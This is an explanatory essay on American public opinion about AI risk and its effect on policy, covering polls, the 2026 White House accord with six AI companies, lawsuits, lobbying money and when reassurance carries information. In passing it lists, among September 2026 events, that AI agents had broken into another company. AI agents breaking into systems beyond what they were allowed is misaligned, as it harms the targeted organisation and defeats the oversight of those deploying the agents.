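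Support for stopping AI depends on how the question is asked. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. But in the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, which also offered a slowdown as an option, only 30% chose a halt. Some people who support a pause probably just want more caution.

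People are less sure who should be in charge of AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, men and voters aged 65 and over preferred that Congress control AI's development, while women and younger voters preferred that the tech industry monitor itself. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

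### From concern to the White House accord

Within weeks of the resignations and warnings of September 2026, the White House had an agreement with six of the largest AI companies.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 September 2026 | President Trump calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" |
| 18 September | Chatbot subscribers sue four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown is an illegal agreement |
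| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 3 November | Midterm elections |
| 12 November | Public Citizen and other nonprofits sue to block further development of the most advanced models |
| 3 December | The White House announces deadlines under the accord |
| 31 December | Companies are due to have internal safety teams and outside auditors |
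| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls are due |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord, which *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes as a one-page voluntary pledge. The companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

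There is some direct evidence that the signatories were thinking about public fear. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed at the White House the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The administration was considering whether to make the promises binding.

But public concern alone can't explain the accord, because Pew's surveys show that concern had barely changed for three years. During that time, President Biden issued an order on AI safety, Trump revoked it, and then Trump signed the accord.

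Several other things had changed by September 2026. Company insiders were warning of extinction, AI agents had broken into another company, an election was near, and leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Any of these could have produced the accord, and they happened too close together to tell from the timing which mattered most. Public fear may have persuaded the White House to act, while the companies had more influence over what it did. The accord was voluntary, although most Americans wanted binding safety standards.

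The lawsuits are even weaker evidence of what most people want, since a few people can sue without persuading anyone else first. A company can be sued for going ahead or for agreeing to slow down. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about AI. The subscribers claim that the same leaders' caution harms customers.

### When does public opinion change policy?

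Political scientists have found that governments often follow public opinion. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined hundreds of shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy changed afterwards, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. In a 2003 review of later research, Paul Burstein concluded that opinion usually affects policy, and has more effect on issues that voters care about.

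Martin Gilens and Page were more pessimistic in 2014. They studied almost 1,800 proposed policy changes. After accounting for what rich people and organised interest groups wanted, they found that average citizens had almost no influence of their own. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same thing, which makes the two groups' influence hard to separate.

Public worry about AI may have less effect than the polls suggest, mainly because few voters treat AI as a top issue. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named it as one of their top two. A politician who ignores the other 94% on AI may lose few votes, even if most of them would like stricter rules. Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business tends to get the rules it wants when voters aren't paying attention, because officials then depend on companies' expertise.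 The accord is now reaching the stage where voters stop paying attention. Few will follow an argument about which records an auditor may read, even though those rules could determine whether the audits find anything.

Opposition to data centres shows that people can hold up AI projects when they pay attention to them. Residents notice a new building on the edge of town, and they can attend the meeting where the council votes on it. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, had counted $64 billion of American data centre projects blocked or delayed by March 2025. Most residents were worried about noise, water and electricity bills rather than a loss of control, so the part of AI that people can most easily stop is not necessarily the part they fear most.

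National attention to AI could also rise suddenly. In the discussion of Jain's poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis for that to happen. Voters in that poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, where AI has already had the most effect. If a crisis did draw attention to AI, politicians might have to act within days, using whatever plans they already had.

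### Advertising, political money and the "hoax"

Public attention makes regulation more likely, so AI companies can gain from public calm even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. The largest effort has been Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who favour light regulation, and an affiliated group announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national policy on AI. Meta has set up its own political funds and run advertisements about the jobs its data centres bring to small towns.

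Political spending can weaken regulation without reassuring the public about AI. One of the fund's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works with immigration authorities. Other politicians could learn that AI safety laws attract well-funded opponents, while voters might never find out that the dispute was about AI.

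Both sides receive funding. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic may sincerely want those safeguards, but strict rules could also be easier for a large company to meet than for a new competitor.

Advertisements about AI's benefits have a better chance of working than promises of safety. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 71% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI for scientific and medical advances. But 78% thought the companies were trying to gain more power, and hardly anyone has a lot of trust in the companies' leaders. People who already believe in the medical benefits may welcome an advertisement about them, but they have little reason to believe the same company when it says its systems are under control.

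Trump tried to reassure the public more bluntly, by calling the fear a hoax. He signed a safety accord 15 days later and said in early November, "I don't mind guardrails". Two weeks after that, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". In the AP-NORC poll, taken between the hoax remark and the accord, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Republicans are less likely than Democrats to call AI's risks very serious (29% to 53% in YouGov's September poll), but this gap had begun to open before Trump called the fear a hoax.

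### When is reassurance information?

Reassurance is informative if the speaker would have said something different had the facts been different. Gigerenzer wanted officials to tell nervous travellers that driving 12 miles is about as dangerous as taking one nonstop flight. Anyone can check that claim against accident records, and the number of miles would go up if flying became more dangerous. Anthropic's risk reports partly pass this test, because the company raised its risk rating in August 2026. Calling the fear a hoax fails the test, because it gives no evidence and would be just as easy to say if the danger were real.

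A true statement can still mislead people about safety. In the experiments on nuclear power and food preservatives, people who read only about a technology's benefits often judged it less dangerous too. A truthful advertisement about a cancer test could likewise make people less afraid of losing control of AI, although it contains nothing about control and so gives them no good reason to be calmer.

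Warnings should face the same test. A campaigner who would call any new model a threat to humanity, however it performed, tells people nothing about that model. Hubinger at least distinguished between models by calling the current ones low-risk while expecting later ones to be dangerous.

The audits under the White House accord could reassure people with or without good reason. If the auditors can publish bad results, a good result will give people a reason to relax. If the companies announce only that an audit took place, people will hear the same announcement whether or not the auditors found a serious fault.
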